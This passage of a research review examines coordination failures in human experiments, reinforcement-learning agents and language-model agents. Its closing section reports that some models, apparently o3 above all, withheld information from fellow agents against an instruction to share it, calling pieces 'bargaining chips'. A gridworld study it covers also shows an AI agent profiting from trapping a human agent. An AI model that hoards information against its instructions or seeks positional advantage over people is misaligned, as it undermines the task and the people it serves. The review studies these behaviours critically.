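How often people chose the shared peak ranged from 9 to 97 per cent, even though it was always one and a half times as high as the private one. What most people chose depended on two payoffs that players receive only when their choices differ. T goes to the player who stays private, and S to the one who goes shared. With T at 85 and S at 10, a player loses 5 points by staying private when the partner goes shared but 50 by going shared alone, so going shared makes sense only if the player is at least 91 per cent sure the partner will too. With T at 25 and S at 40, the losses are 65 and 20, and 24 per cent is enough. With T at 65, raising S from 10 to 40 increased the shared choice from 10 to 84 per cent, so someone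 who wants a group to reach its shared goal may get further by reducing the loss from failed attempts than by raising the shared payoff.

The basins of attraction explain most of the change between the first period and the last. In seven games, the proportion of students who chose the shared option in period 1 was below the threshold belief at which it becomes the better reply, and in all seven the proportion then fell. In the other nine, it started above the threshold, then rose in six and fell in three. The three where it fell were the only ones of the nine where it had started less than 20 percentage points above the threshold. Silva, using a different measure, which weighs the shared payoff against the risk of going alone, also found that groups needed a wider margin to settle on the shared option than on the private one.

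Risk dominance predicted behaviour less well. The shared choice was risk dominant in eight of the sixteen games, but in one of those, with T at 45 and S at 20, only 40 per cent of students were choosing it by the end. With T at 85 and S at 40, 50 per cent chose it, even though the private choice was risk dominant. So risk dominance isn't sufficient to bring most people to the shared peak. It isn't necessary either, because in several sessions of the earlier experiments everyone reached the shared peak in games where the private choice was risk dominant.

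Groups playing the same game also sometimes reached opposite outcomes. With T at 25 and S at 10, the rate of the shared choice rose above 90 per cent in one session and fell below 20 per cent in another. Each session had only 16 to 22 students, so a few cautious early choices could have pushed a group towards the private peak.

Students who chose the private payoff were probably cautious because they doubted each other, rather than because they disliked risk. Dal Bó and colleagues tested this by giving another 70 students chances in a lottery instead of money, so that 90 points became a 90 per cent chance of winning $35. Anyone who wants the $35 should prefer a larger chance of winning it, whatever they feel about risk. Behaviour hardly changed, differing significantly in three of the sixteen games in period 1 and in none by period 15.

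The number of games on the screen mattered more. Another 134 students played only one of the sixteen games, and they chose the shared option more often than those who played all of them at once. With T at 65 and S at 20, the shared choice became common over time, although the private choice is risk dominant there. Students who played a single game with five options behaved much like those who had two, which counts against Dal Bó and colleagues' first explanation, that sixteen games were too much to think about. They found better evidence of spillover between games. In the first period, students were more likely to choose the shared option in a game if the games next to it on the screen favoured that option. The stakes also differed, because the experimenters paid for one decision out of 240 when students played sixteen games and for one out of 15 when they played one. None of the treatments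 separates this difference from the number of games.

### Stronger incentives and wider gaps

In 2001, Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John Van Huyck tested whether people respond to the size of the losses from a wrong choice as well as to their ratio, which sets how sure a player must be of the partner before the shared option is the better choice. That threshold was 80 per cent in all three of their games, but a wrong choice lost more than three times as much in the game with the strongest incentive as in the one with the weakest. In the data that Dal Bó and colleagues pooled, 55 per cent of people with the middle incentive chose the shared option in period 8, compared with 31 per cent of those with the strongest.

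However, the private peak rose along with the incentive. In Silva's list of payoffs, the shared peak was set at 10, and the private peak was 2.7 in the game with the weakest incentive and 8.9 in the one with the strongest. The private option also became safer. With the weakest incentive, its payoff was 9.3 if the partner chose the shared option and 2.7 otherwise, while with the strongest it was 7.8 if the partner chose the shared option and 8.9 otherwise.

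In *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games*, Dubois, Willinger and Nguyen Van separated these changes. When they made the private option's payoff depend less on the partner, relative to the shared option's payoff, and kept the incentive constant, many more people chose the private option. The published version, *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental stag‐hunt games* (2012), reports that strengthening the incentive alone had no effect on how often people chose each option. It did make them more likely to play the best reply and more sensitive to what had happened in earlier rounds, as Battalio and colleagues had found. Stronger incentives thus seem to move a group more strongly towards whichever outcome it is already approaching.

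Silva's comparison of two games with equal basins gives the clearest evidence that the heights of the peaks affect choices independently of basin size. In both games, a player lost 11 points by choosing the private option when the partner chose the shared one, and 13 by choosing the shared option alone. The shared peak was 1 point higher than the private one in the first game and 71 points higher in the second. After 75 rounds, 50 per cent of players chose the shared option in the first game and 88 per cent in the second. Jagau (2024), in *To Catch a Stag*, likewise found that payoff dominance and risk dominance each affect choices independently.

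With a gap of 1 point, the outcome varied widely between sessions. Everyone finished at the shared peak in one, almost everyone finished at the private peak in another, and two others split about evenly between the two peaks.

### Larger groups

In 1990 Van Huyck, Battalio and Richard Beil published an experiment in which one cautious person could spoil the shared goal for everyone. Each member of a group of 14 to 16 people picked a whole number from 1 to 7, which stood for effort. The payoff in dollars was

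0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (own number).

Each person earns $1.30 if everyone picks 7 and $0.70 if everyone picks 1. Someone who picks 7 while another member picks 1 earns only $0.10. The game has seven equilibria, one for each number that everyone could pick together.

If the others will each pick either 7 or 1, picking 7 is worthwhile only if there is at least an even chance that all of them pick 7. In a group of 15 whose members choose independently, each of the other 14 must therefore have at least about a 95 per cent chance of picking 7. The groups quickly fell to the lowest number and stayed there. *When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006), a survey of such experiments, lists several replications with groups of 6 to 14.

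When Van Huyck and colleagues removed the charge for a player's own number, nobody lost anything by choosing a high one, and groups moved quickly to 7. When they brought the charge back, groups fell back to low numbers, even those that had just reached the best outcome. Players who kept the same partner reached 7 with the charge in place, but players who were re-paired each round did not.

In another experiment, published in 1991, payoffs depended on the group's median choice instead of its lowest, so a single low choice could do little harm. Groups of nine tended to stay near their first-round median, and neither collapsed nor reached the best outcome. Devetag and Ortmann point out that the payoffs also changed in other ways, with much heavier losses for anyone far from the median, so the two experiments don't show how much of the difference in results came from using the median.

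Later researchers found several changes that help groups reach the highest shared payoff. Jordi Brandts and David Cooper raised the payoff at the highest effort while keeping the payoff at the lowest fixed, and more groups succeeded. Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt got the same result in groups of two and three by lowering the cost of effort. Siegfried Berninghaus and Karl-Martin Ehrhart had some success by giving groups more rounds with less money at stake in each, so that players risked less when they tried a higher effort.

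From such results, Devetag and Ortmann conclude that coordination failure is likely to be the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. That seems right for partners who stay together and for groups whose members lose little by trying to coordinate. It fits less well with the large groups in the original experiment and with Silva's sessions, most of which ended with at least half of the participants choosing the private option. Silva's sessions aren't a fair sample of the world either, because Silva selected games in which the private choice was risk dominant.

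### When the private choice is dominant

Many people choose the shared option even in prisoner's dilemmas like case C. In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran games with 1,993 people, and about half chose the shared option even though the private one would have paid them more whatever their partner did. In the largest experiment, 1,609 online workers each played one game, and between 47 and 64 per cent chose the shared option, depending on the payoffs.

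Gächter and colleagues varied greed, fear and the gap between R and P separately, measuring each as a proportion. R was always 500, while T was 600 or 800 and P was 200 or 400. In every experiment, people made the shared choice more often when the gap between R and P was wider. In the largest experiment, the rate rose from about 52 per cent with P at 400 to 59 per cent with P at 200. Greed reduced the rate when people played all eight games, but not when each person played only one. Fear made no significant difference in any experiment, whereas S had a large effect in the stag hunts.

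An earlier paper, *Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018), had suggested otherwise. It combined 96 prisoner's dilemma studies and found that fear best explained differences in cooperation between games played once, while greed best explained those between games repeated a fixed number of times. Gächter and colleagues reran the analysis of one-shot games and found that some were not strict prisoner's dilemmas, and that in others the group earned at least as much if only one player cooperated as if both did. After they removed both kinds, neither fear nor greed had a significant effect, but the gap between the peaks still did. Only 36 of the 73 games remained, so the reanalysis could have missed a moderate effect of fear.

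People were also more likely to choose the shared goal if they expected their partner to. This makes sense for someone who dislikes taking advantage of a willing partner, but not for a purely self-interested agent. In case C, if that dislike is worth more than 2 points to a player, T is effectively below 10 and the player is in a stag hunt.

Public goods games extend the prisoner's dilemma to groups and let people choose how much to give. In a typical version, each of four people receives 100 tokens and divides them between a private account and a group account. Every token in the group account pays a fixed amount to all four members, including its contributor. If that amount is 0.4 tokens, contributing one token leaves the contributor 0.6 tokens worse off but earns the group 1.6 in total. As long as contributors get back less than 1 token for each one they give, each person earns the most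 by keeping everything, whatever the others do. Yet all four earn more if everyone contributes than if no one does.

Zelmer (2003), in *Linear Public Goods Experiments*, combined 27 studies covering 711 groups and found that people contribute more when their private return from contributing is higher and when groups keep the same members. They contribute less when they have taken part in such experiments before. So people respond to what contributing costs them, even though a purely selfish person would contribute nothing at any of the returns studied.

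People may respond less to changes in incentives when they decide only once. Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2023), in *No response to changes in marginal incentives in one-shot public good experiments*, asked 952 people for a single contribution with no feedback. Doubling the private return on each contributed token from 0.4 to 0.8 cut the contributor's net loss per token from 0.6 to 0.2. It also raised each person's gain from full cooperation from 60 to 220, but contributions did not differ significantly. The result was the same for students in a laboratory, students online and members of the British public.

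Struwe and colleagues could reliably detect differences of about 8 percentage points or more. In Gächter and colleagues' largest experiment, the gap between the peaks had a slightly smaller effect, so the two results are compatible. Struwe and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with an online experiment by van den Berg and colleagues, in which contributions rose from below 40 per cent to almost 70 per cent as the private return went from 0.4 to 0.7. This pattern appeared even in the first round, although those participants made further decisions afterwards. People may pay closer attention to payoffs when they expect to use them again.

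### Students, small stakes and strangers

Most of these participants were students, who may be less cooperative than other adults. In Gächter and colleagues' experiment, students chose the shared option in an average of 3.0 of eight games, and online workers in 3.9. Greed and the gap between the peaks affected both groups in the same direction, so results from students may be better evidence of how payoffs change behaviour than of how often people in general cooperate.

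Little money was at stake in each choice. Students in Dal Bó and colleagues' experiment earned about $34 on average for less than an hour, but the $10.50 difference between the two peaks had only a 1 in 240 chance of counting, so it was worth about 4 cents per choice. Gächter and colleagues cite studies of public goods games in which higher stakes made little difference, but no participant's salary or career depended on the private option in any of these experiments.

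Pairing strangers in experiments probably understates how well people reach a larger shared payoff in ordinary life. Experimenters change partners so that nobody can reward or punish anyone later, whereas colleagues and neighbours meet again. Comparing earlier stag hunt experiments with a threshold of 0.8, Dal Bó and colleagues found more shared choices when the same two people could expect to meet more often.

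The goals in the experiments also had no meaning apart from money. Dal Bó and colleagues labelled the options 1 and 2, and Gächter and colleagues labelled them A and B, so participants had to work out from the payoffs alone that they had a goal in common.

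## Do learning agents find the shared optimum?

Unlike the people in these experiments, a reinforcement-learning agent usually can't see the payoffs before it chooses. It tries actions and comes to favour those that have brought high rewards. In independent reinforcement learning, each agent learns this way from its own reward and treats the other agents as part of its surroundings. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, call this reactive training. It works very well when one agent can gain only what another loses, but in other games it can lead a whole group to a poor outcome.

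If independent learners settle on fixed choices, those choices form an equilibrium, so in case C they can settle only at their private sites. Case A has two equilibria, and which one the learners reach depends largely on what happens while they are still choosing at random.

### How early failures become a habit

Suppose two learners start case A knowing nothing about it. Both choose at random and keep a running average of the reward from each site. An agent that goes to the shared site finds its partner there half the time, so its average reward there is 5. The private site always gives 6, so both agents start to favour it. Suppose they eventually choose the private site except for one choice in ten, which they still make at random to explore. Each is then at the shared site only 5 per cent of the time, so a visit there yields 0.5 on average. Their estimates for the shared site fall from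 5 towards 0.5, and later experience does not correct them.

Researchers call this relative overgeneralisation. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes it as agents undervaluing the best joint actions because they learn in isolation. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) traces it to the start of training, when an agent's partners have not yet learned to cooperate. Even agents that all receive the same reward, and so have no conflict of interest, can miss the shared optimum in this way if mismatched choices carry a large penalty.

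At the start of training, a partner is equally likely to choose either site, as risk dominance assumes. If the private site's reward were 4 instead of 6, the shared site's early average of 5 would be higher. Both agents would go there more often, its average would rise, and the same process would lead them to the shared peak.

A common remedy is to make learners optimistic, so that they give less weight to disappointing results, since a partner may improve. Hysteretic Q-learning, for example, raises an estimate quickly after a good result and lowers it slowly after a bad one. In case A, a learner that remembered only the best result from each site would compare 10 with 6 and choose the shared site. But luck can mislead such a learner. If the private site gave 15 one time in ten and 5 otherwise, it would still average 6, but the learner would remember the 15 and choose the private site. Palmer,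 Savani and Tuyls (2018), in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, identify this weakness in hysteretic learning. Optimism doesn't help in case C either, where the best result is 12 at the private site and 10 at the shared one.

Random variation in what learners experience can also move them off the private peak. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a learner play both sides of a stag hunt, starting from the private choice. The learner updated its estimates from batches of recent rounds, and it reached the shared choice sooner when the batches were smaller. A small batch sometimes contains several rounds in which both sides tried the shared choice, which makes that choice look better than it usually is.

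When exploration is rare, Geng and colleagues' formulas give the rates of leaving each peak as roughly

leaving private: exp[−(B/η) × ((P − S)/(R − S))²]

leaving shared: exp[−(B/η) × ((R − T)/(T − P))²]

where B is the batch size and η is the learning rate, or how far each batch moves the estimates. With case B's payoffs the two squared terms are 0.36 and 1, so the learner leaves the private peak more readily than the shared one, even though the private choice is risk dominant. From the private peak, a rare visit to the shared site pays either 10 or 0, so the estimate for that site swings widely. From the shared peak, a rare visit to the private site pays 8 or 6, and the estimate hardly moves. Learners who misjudge payoffs can thus favour a different peak from agents who know the payoffs and occasionally slip.

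This does little to help the learner leave the private peak. With 64 rounds in a batch and a learning rate of 0.1, the rate of leaving in case B is about 1 in 10^100. Using a single learner for both sides also makes switching easier, because both sides change strategy at once. Two separate learners would have to make the same lucky mistake at about the same time.

### Finding the shared goal in longer tasks

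Going to the shared site is a single choice in case A, but most tasks take a long series of actions. Leibo and colleagues gave each independent learner its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. The learners played a fruit-gathering game and a hunting game called Wolfpack. Their behaviour changed with the environment, including how plentiful the resource was, and competition over shared resources could produce conflict.

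When nothing rewards alignment, agents have to cooperate by chance before they can learn that cooperation is rewarded. Peysakhovich and Lerer built a small example on a five-by-five grid. An agent gets 1 point for picking a plant. If both agents step on a stag together, each gets 5 points, but an agent that steps on it alone loses points. When the stag moved towards the nearest agent, that agent often met it alone during early exploration and learned to keep away. When the stag ran away instead, the agents never learned to hunt it, because they were unlikely to reach it together by chance. In both cases, the agents missed the shared optimum, which was still worth 5 points to each of them.

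### Giving weight to a partner's reward

Peysakhovich and Lerer's remedy was to change what the agent maximises. A prosocial agent, in their sense, values an outcome at

(1 − α) × its own reward + α × its partner's reward.

An agent with α = 0 is selfish, and one with α = 0.5 counts both rewards equally. In case A, raising α lowers the threshold for choosing the shared site from 0.6 to 0.6 × (1 − α), which is 0.3 at α = 0.5. Against a partner that chooses at random, an agent with α = 0.5 values the shared site at 6.5 and the private site at 4.5, so early experience now leads it towards the shared site. A selfish agent ranks the private site higher against the same partner, but an α just above 1/6 is enough to reverse that ranking.

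Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that in any two-player stag hunt, the shared equilibrium's basin of attraction grows as either agent becomes more prosocial. In their simulations, selfish pairs often failed to reach this equilibrium when hunting alone carried a large penalty. Making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial, though it didn't guarantee success. When the prosocial agent pursues the shared goal more often, its selfish partner gets more reward from pursuing it too, and learns to do so.

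Someone who cares only about their own agent's reward may therefore have reason to make that agent care about its partner's. This partly answers Willis and colleagues' objection that self-interested agents would have no reason to care about their partners' rewards, though it applies to stag hunts and not to the prisoner's dilemma. In case C, a selfish partner has no reason to follow, so an agent that makes the shared choice out of concern for its partner gets 0 while the partner gets 12. Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge this risk of exploitation. They also say that an agent does better by staying selfish if its partner adapts too little to learn the shared choice.

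A single prosocial agent has less influence in a larger group. With five agents in a star-shaped network, where one central agent plays the stag hunt with each of the others, making the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that everyone reached the shared optimum. When all five played with one another, making one agent prosocial had little effect. In a version of Van Huyck and colleagues' lowest-effort game, five learners coordinated poorly even when all of them were prosocial. If the other four agents choose at random among the six effort levels, they all pick the highest only once in 1,296 rounds on average, so a learner almost never sees high effort benefit anyone.

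In 2020, Ishan Durugkar, Elad Liebman and Peter Stone studied a related problem, in which agents share a task but have individual preferences about how to do it. They combined the task reward and the preferences in a weighted sum, and found that agents trained on some mixtures did better on the shared task than agents trained on the task reward alone.

### When agents don't know whether their interests agree

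So far the learners have played one game with fixed payoffs. Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, trained ten agents on a range of games. In each game, two agents had four coins each and could give them to a common pot or keep them. A multiplier between 0.5 and 3.5 scaled the pot before the agents split it equally. Each coin given returns half the multiplier to the giver, so a selfish agent gains by giving only if the multiplier is above 2. Giving raises the pair's total whenever the multiplier is above 1.

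The agents saw the exact multiplier in one condition and a noisy reading of it in another. The noise was random with a standard deviation of 2, which is large for a range only 3 wide. The last column of the table shows the calculated share of the time a selfish agent would give if it followed the best available rule, which is to give whenever the noisy reading is above 2.

| Multiplier | Each earns if both give | Each earns if both keep | Gave, exact reading | Gave, noisy reading | Best selfish rule, noisy reading |
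|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 0% | 9% | 23% |
| 1.0 | 4 | 4 | 2% | 12% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 6 | 4 | 78% | 16% | 40% |
| 3.5 | 14 | 4 | 98% | 40% | 77% |

At a multiplier of 3.5, the agents' interests align completely, and giving is the better choice whatever the partner does. The noise still cut giving from 98 to 40 per cent. By the calculation in the last column, poor information explains a fall only to about 77 per cent. The rest must come from how the agents learned, since at every multiplier they gave less often than their own interests warranted.

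The 78 per cent cooperation rate at a multiplier of 1.5 is surprisingly high, because a selfish agent earns more in that game by keeping its coins. Orzan and colleagues suggest that their learning algorithm doesn't reliably reach an equilibrium, or that habits from games with higher multipliers carried over. Simpler learners, which kept a separate estimate for each game, learned to keep their coins. Geng and colleagues also found learners cooperating against their own interests, in a one-shot game where an agent could pay 1 to give its partner 2. Learners that started with optimistic estimates mostly cooperated as long as they explored less than about 29 per cent of the time. With more exploration, they discovered that defecting earned more, and cooperation collapsed. Learners may therefore cooperate at a high rate only because they haven't tried defecting often enough.

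Orzan and colleagues then added an imagined reward, equal to what the agent would earn by playing against itself. It made up nine-tenths of what the agent maximised. With noisy readings, agents that imagined a partner like themselves gave more, whether or not giving helped the pair. Giving rose from 40 to 78 per cent at a multiplier of 3.5, from 16 to 45 per cent at 1.5, and from 9 to 31 per cent at 0.5, where every coin given makes the pair poorer.

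### Steering each learning step toward the group

Another approach is to leave the rewards alone and change how agents learn from them. Many algorithms adjust a policy in small steps along a gradient, the direction that raises the reward fastest. In case A, we can treat an agent's policy as a single number, the probability that it goes shared. If its partner goes shared half the time, raising this number by one percentage point lowers the agent's own expected payoff by 0.01 and raises the pair's total by 0.04, so the individual and collective gradients point in opposite directions.

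Altruistic Gradient Adjustment (AgA), from Li and colleagues, combines the two. Each agent's step follows

g_c + λ(g_i + H g_c),

where g_c is the collective gradient, g_i is the agent's own, and H describes how the collective gradient changes nearby. The number λ sets the strength of the adjustment. Li and colleagues proved that near a point where the collective gradient is zero, the right sign of λ pulls learning towards the point if it is stable and pushes it away if it is unstable.

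That guarantee is local. In case A, if one agent alone moves away from either equilibrium, the pair's total falls, so both equilibria are stable. Agents that start near the private equilibrium could converge to it even while they follow the group's objective.

Li and colleagues tested AgA in a two-player game. Each player has 1 unit to keep or contribute, and the players split 1.5 times whatever they contribute. The total is 2 if both keep everything and 3 if both contribute everything. Within 100 learning steps, agents that followed their own gradients reached an average total of 2.32, agents that followed the collective gradient reached 2.81, and AgA reached 2.90. AgA needed fewer than half as many steps as the collective gradient alone, but each step took more than twice as long, and it ran slightly longer overall (1,035 against 910 milliseconds).

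AgA's advantage was larger in more complex games. In Cleanup, agents earn rewards for picking apples but not for cleaning a polluted river, and the apples stop growing unless someone cleans it. With five agents, AgA's total reward was about 56 per cent higher than that of the next best method. In a battle from the video game StarCraft II, where each of ten units earned rewards for the damage it did itself, AgA won 93 per cent of the time. Each result comes from only three training runs.

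A group can earn a large total reward while dividing the work unequally. Kim and Sycara (2025) found in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* that when four agents trained on the group's reward in Cleanup, one learned to take most of the apples while another mainly cleaned. Their method, FCGrad, checks whether an agent's own gradient conflicts with the collective one. If the two agree, the agent follows a weighted mixture. If they conflict, it favours the objective with the lower current value and removes from that gradient the part that would harm the other.

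Kim and Sycara proved that a small enough step of this kind lowers neither objective. But an agent can meet that condition without changing its policy at all. With the single dial in case A, removing the harmful part of either gradient leaves no update, so a pair that starts at 50 per cent would stay there. The method can make progress only if the policies allow some change that helps one objective without harming the other.

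In Cleanup, agents trained with FCGrad earned about as much in total as agents trained on the group's reward, and their shares were more equal. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality where 0 means equal shares, was 0.22 with FCGrad, 0.33 with AgA and 0.56 with training on the group's reward. Kim and Sycara also proved that every agent's reward converges to the same value, but only if the gradients keep conflicting, which they concede may not happen in practice.

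AgA learned poorly in Kim and Sycara's version of Cleanup, although it had been the best method in Li and colleagues' version. Kim and Sycara used four agents instead of five and fixed their starting places, two near the apples and two near the waste. This suggests that the methods' rankings depend heavily on the details of the test.

Neither method shows that self-interested agents find the shared optimum by themselves, because a designer has put the group's objective into every learning step. In case C, an agent that went back to following its own gradient would earn 12 instead of 10 for as long as its partner kept choosing the shared goal. The methods suit an organisation that trains all the agents, and are less useful when each agent has a different owner.

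### Valuing the future

If the agents meet repeatedly and remember what happened, self-interest alone can sustain the shared choice in case C. Geng and colleagues worked out the conditions for this, which depend on the discount factor δ, the present value to an agent of one unit of reward in the next round. If δ is 0.9, a reward of 10 next round is worth 9 now.

One stable arrangement is "win-stay, lose-shift", in which both agents go shared if they made the same choice in the previous round and both go private if their choices differed. An agent in case C that breaks this pattern once earns 12 instead of 10 in that round. In the next round both agents go private and it earns 6 instead of 10, and then both return to the shared site. The agent loses overall if 4δ is more than 2, so δ must be above 0.5. Geng and colleagues analyse a game in which an agent can give up c to give its partner b,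 and the same reasoning there gives δ > c/(b − c).

The better-known tit for tat, which copies the partner's last move, is not stable among these learners. An agent facing tit for tat does better by always cooperating if it values the future enough, and by always defecting otherwise.

Geng and colleagues found similar conditions for cooperation when present choices affect later rewards in other ways. If agents rarely meet the same partner but can see a partner's reputation with probability q, cooperation is stable when δq > c/b. Agents may also be able to sustain cooperation without any information about each other if their choices affect a common resource. Suppose helping is worth b_A when the resource is healthy and b_B when it is degraded, and any defection degrades it. Cooperation is then stable when δ > c/(b_A − b_B). This effect is weaker in larger groups because each member has less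 influence on the resource. With the values in one of their simulations, the formula allows stable cooperation only in groups of up to four.

In simulations that started with every agent defecting, the learners moved to cooperation in all these settings. They had a discount factor of 0.999, so a reward a hundred rounds away still counted for about 90 per cent of its value. The formulas show only that cooperation lasts once agents reach it. Reaching cooperation depended on the same random variation between batches that moved the stag hunt learner.

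Foresight helps less in case A. As Peysakhovich and Lerer point out, remembering past rounds can't create a better equilibrium in a stag hunt, because the best outcome is already an equilibrium. Valuing future rewards overcomes the temptation to cheat, but learners who have stopped visiting the shared site may have no good experience of it that would lead them to expect a reward there.

### Unrelated goals in a shared space

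Agents can also get in each other's way when they have no common goal, because many final goals require the same intermediate things, such as resources or room to move. Harris and Suo looked for this effect in *Instrumental convergence* (2022), using a maze of 31 cells with two agents, H (for human) and A (for AI). They drew many pairs of reward functions at random, one for each agent and independent of each other. For every combination of positions, they measured how much reward each agent could expect, averaged over all the pairs. This average indicates how useful a position is to an agent whatever its goal.

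The agents' final goals were uncorrelated. But when the agents cared mainly about immediate rewards, a position's usefulness to A had a correlation of −0.54 with its usefulness to H, so positions that were good for A tended to be bad for H. H's prospects were best when it stood at a junction and A was at a dead end.

The agents could pass through each other, so they were not competing for cells. Their rewards were linked, though, because Harris and Suo drew a separate reward for every pair of positions. Each time A moved, H faced a new set of rewards. If each agent's reward had depended only on its own cell, neither could have affected the other, and the correlation across all 961 pairs of positions would have been exactly zero. Independent goals alone would therefore not have produced the conflict, which came entirely from rewards that depended on both agents' positions. Farzulla's simulations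 of shared and separate states showed a similar contrast.

The order of training also put H at a disadvantage. H learned first, and A then learned against H's fixed behaviour, so H could not respond. Harris and Suo intended this to represent an AI that learns much faster than people do. The result is therefore less informative about agents that learn at similar speeds.

When Harris and Suo stopped the agents from occupying the same cell, the effect depended on how far ahead the agents looked. For short-sighted agents the correlation weakened from −0.54 to −0.45, because both now did worse when next to each other and so shared an interest in keeping apart. For far-sighted agents it strengthened from −0.32 to −0.45, because A gained from positions where it could trap H in a dead-end corridor. Harris and Suo describe their evidence as anecdotal, not systematic. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial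 agents pursue power by default?*, uses decision theory to reach a similarly cautious conclusion, finding some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of final goals but arguing that it may have limited use for predicting what an agent will do.

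## What do language-model agents do when only their instructions name the shared goal?

A learning algorithm discovers its payoffs by earning them, but a language-model agent usually reads about them in its prompt, the text it receives before it acts. The prompt also describes the situation and often sets a goal. Earning payoffs during an experiment doesn't change the underlying model, so payoffs and instructions both reach the agent as text, and it can act on either.

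In case E, an agent loses nothing by following an instruction to pursue the shared goal, so an obedient agent should help every time.

### Information that costs nothing to share

Yadav and colleagues test this in their information-sharing experiment, where ten copies of one model work for 20 rounds in an imaginary company. There are 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or a region's sales data, and each agent starts with its own set. Each agent also has two tasks at any time, each requiring four particular pieces. An agent earns $10,000 for submitting a task and then receives a new one. A public directory lists which agents hold each piece.

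On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit tasks any number of times. It can also send a false value, which halves the recipient's revenue from the task and costs the sender nothing.

The group does best when each agent asks every listed holder for each piece it lacks, sends whatever others ask for, and submits a task as soon as it can. Pieces requested in one round arrive in time for the next, so an agent can finish two tasks every two rounds. Over 20 rounds, ten agents should finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A program following this policy averaged 204, slightly more because the pieces spread as agents share them. Yadav and colleagues treat 204 as the ceiling.

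In a test of eight models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79 per cent of the ceiling, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65 per cent and OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50 per cent. The more capable o3 reached only 17 per cent. Across all eight, the correlation between general capability and tasks completed was 0.16, though a sample of eight is too small to rule out a moderate relationship.

The match with case E is imperfect because agents remember earlier rounds. A selfish agent might send pieces to earn favours, or hold them back to trade. This bargaining can make sense for one agent, but it delays the group's work and goes against the instruction.

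### Unwilling or unable?

An agent may fail to help because it doesn't pursue the shared goal, or because it pursues the goal badly. Yadav and colleagues tried to separate these causes by automating one half of each exchange. In one condition, the system sent every request an agent needed to make, and the agents decided whether to reply. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully, and the agents only had to ask and submit. The last column of the table shows how often the agents' written thoughts mentioned withholding, leverage or putting their own tasks first.

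| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated | Thoughts about withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% | 0.1% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 39.3% |
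| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | 0.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash did well when it only had to reply and badly when it had to ask, so its problem was mostly a lack of competence. o3, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini showed the opposite pattern, exceeding 90 per cent when the system replied for them but staying below 20 per cent when they had to reply themselves. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these three models actively withhold information.

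The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. Automating the replies removes both the choice of whether to reply and the work of replying. To send a piece, an agent has to give the recipient's name, the piece's exact name and its value in a fixed format, and neither condition tests whether a willing agent can do this reliably for many requests at once.

The results for o3-mini suggest that workload mattered. Its output fell from 50 to 17 per cent of the ceiling when the system made the agents' requests for them, although the agents still answered 77 per cent of requests. A task can need four pieces from other agents, and at that reply rate all four would arrive only about a third of the time. The o3-mini agents also submitted 61 per cent of the tasks for which they already held every piece, compared with 95 per cent when nothing was automated. Neither selfishness nor a wish to outdo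 the others explains this, because leaving one's own finished task unsubmitted helps nobody.

The written thoughts are much stronger evidence of deliberate withholding for o3 than for the other models. In one thought, o3 wrote that it would wait for replies before sending anything, and in another it called a piece of information a bargaining chip. GPT-5 mini also wrote about trades, though less often. o3-mini almost never wrote about withholding, despite scoring nearly as badly as o3 when requests were automated.

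These thoughts are also weaker evidence than their name suggests. The prompt required every agent to explain its strategy in a field, so the thoughts are part of its answer and not a record of how the model reached it. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that such text may rationalise a choice instead of determining it. They classified the thoughts by searching for set phrases, and the word "leverage" alone counted as a match. The thoughts also seem to come from a different mix of runs, since o3-mini averaged 27 tasks in them and 103 in the main results. The thoughts and the poor output together make a reasonable case that o3 was bargaining, but the cause of o3-mini's results remains unclear.

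### Clearer instructions, a small bonus and less to compare

Yadav and colleagues then tried three remedies. The first spelled out the best policy in three steps: request, send, submit. The second paid the sender $1,000, a tenth of a task's value, for each truthful piece it sent. The third hid the other agents' revenues, along with public system messages and the agent's own earlier thoughts. The table gives the average number of tasks completed over five runs. The maximum is 204.

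| Model | No change | Steps spelled out | Bonus for sharing | Revenues hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| GPT-5 mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |

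With the bonus, agents are no longer indifferent to sharing, as they were in case E, and sharing becomes the dominant choice. The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, as one would expect if o3 had been holding back because it had no reason to send. Yet o3 still reached only half the ceiling, although even a purely selfish agent would now have sent everything. The bonus raised the proportion of requests that o3 answered from 60 to 69 per cent. It also raised the proportion of completable tasks that o3 submitted from 45 to 77 per cent, even though it paid nothing for submitting.

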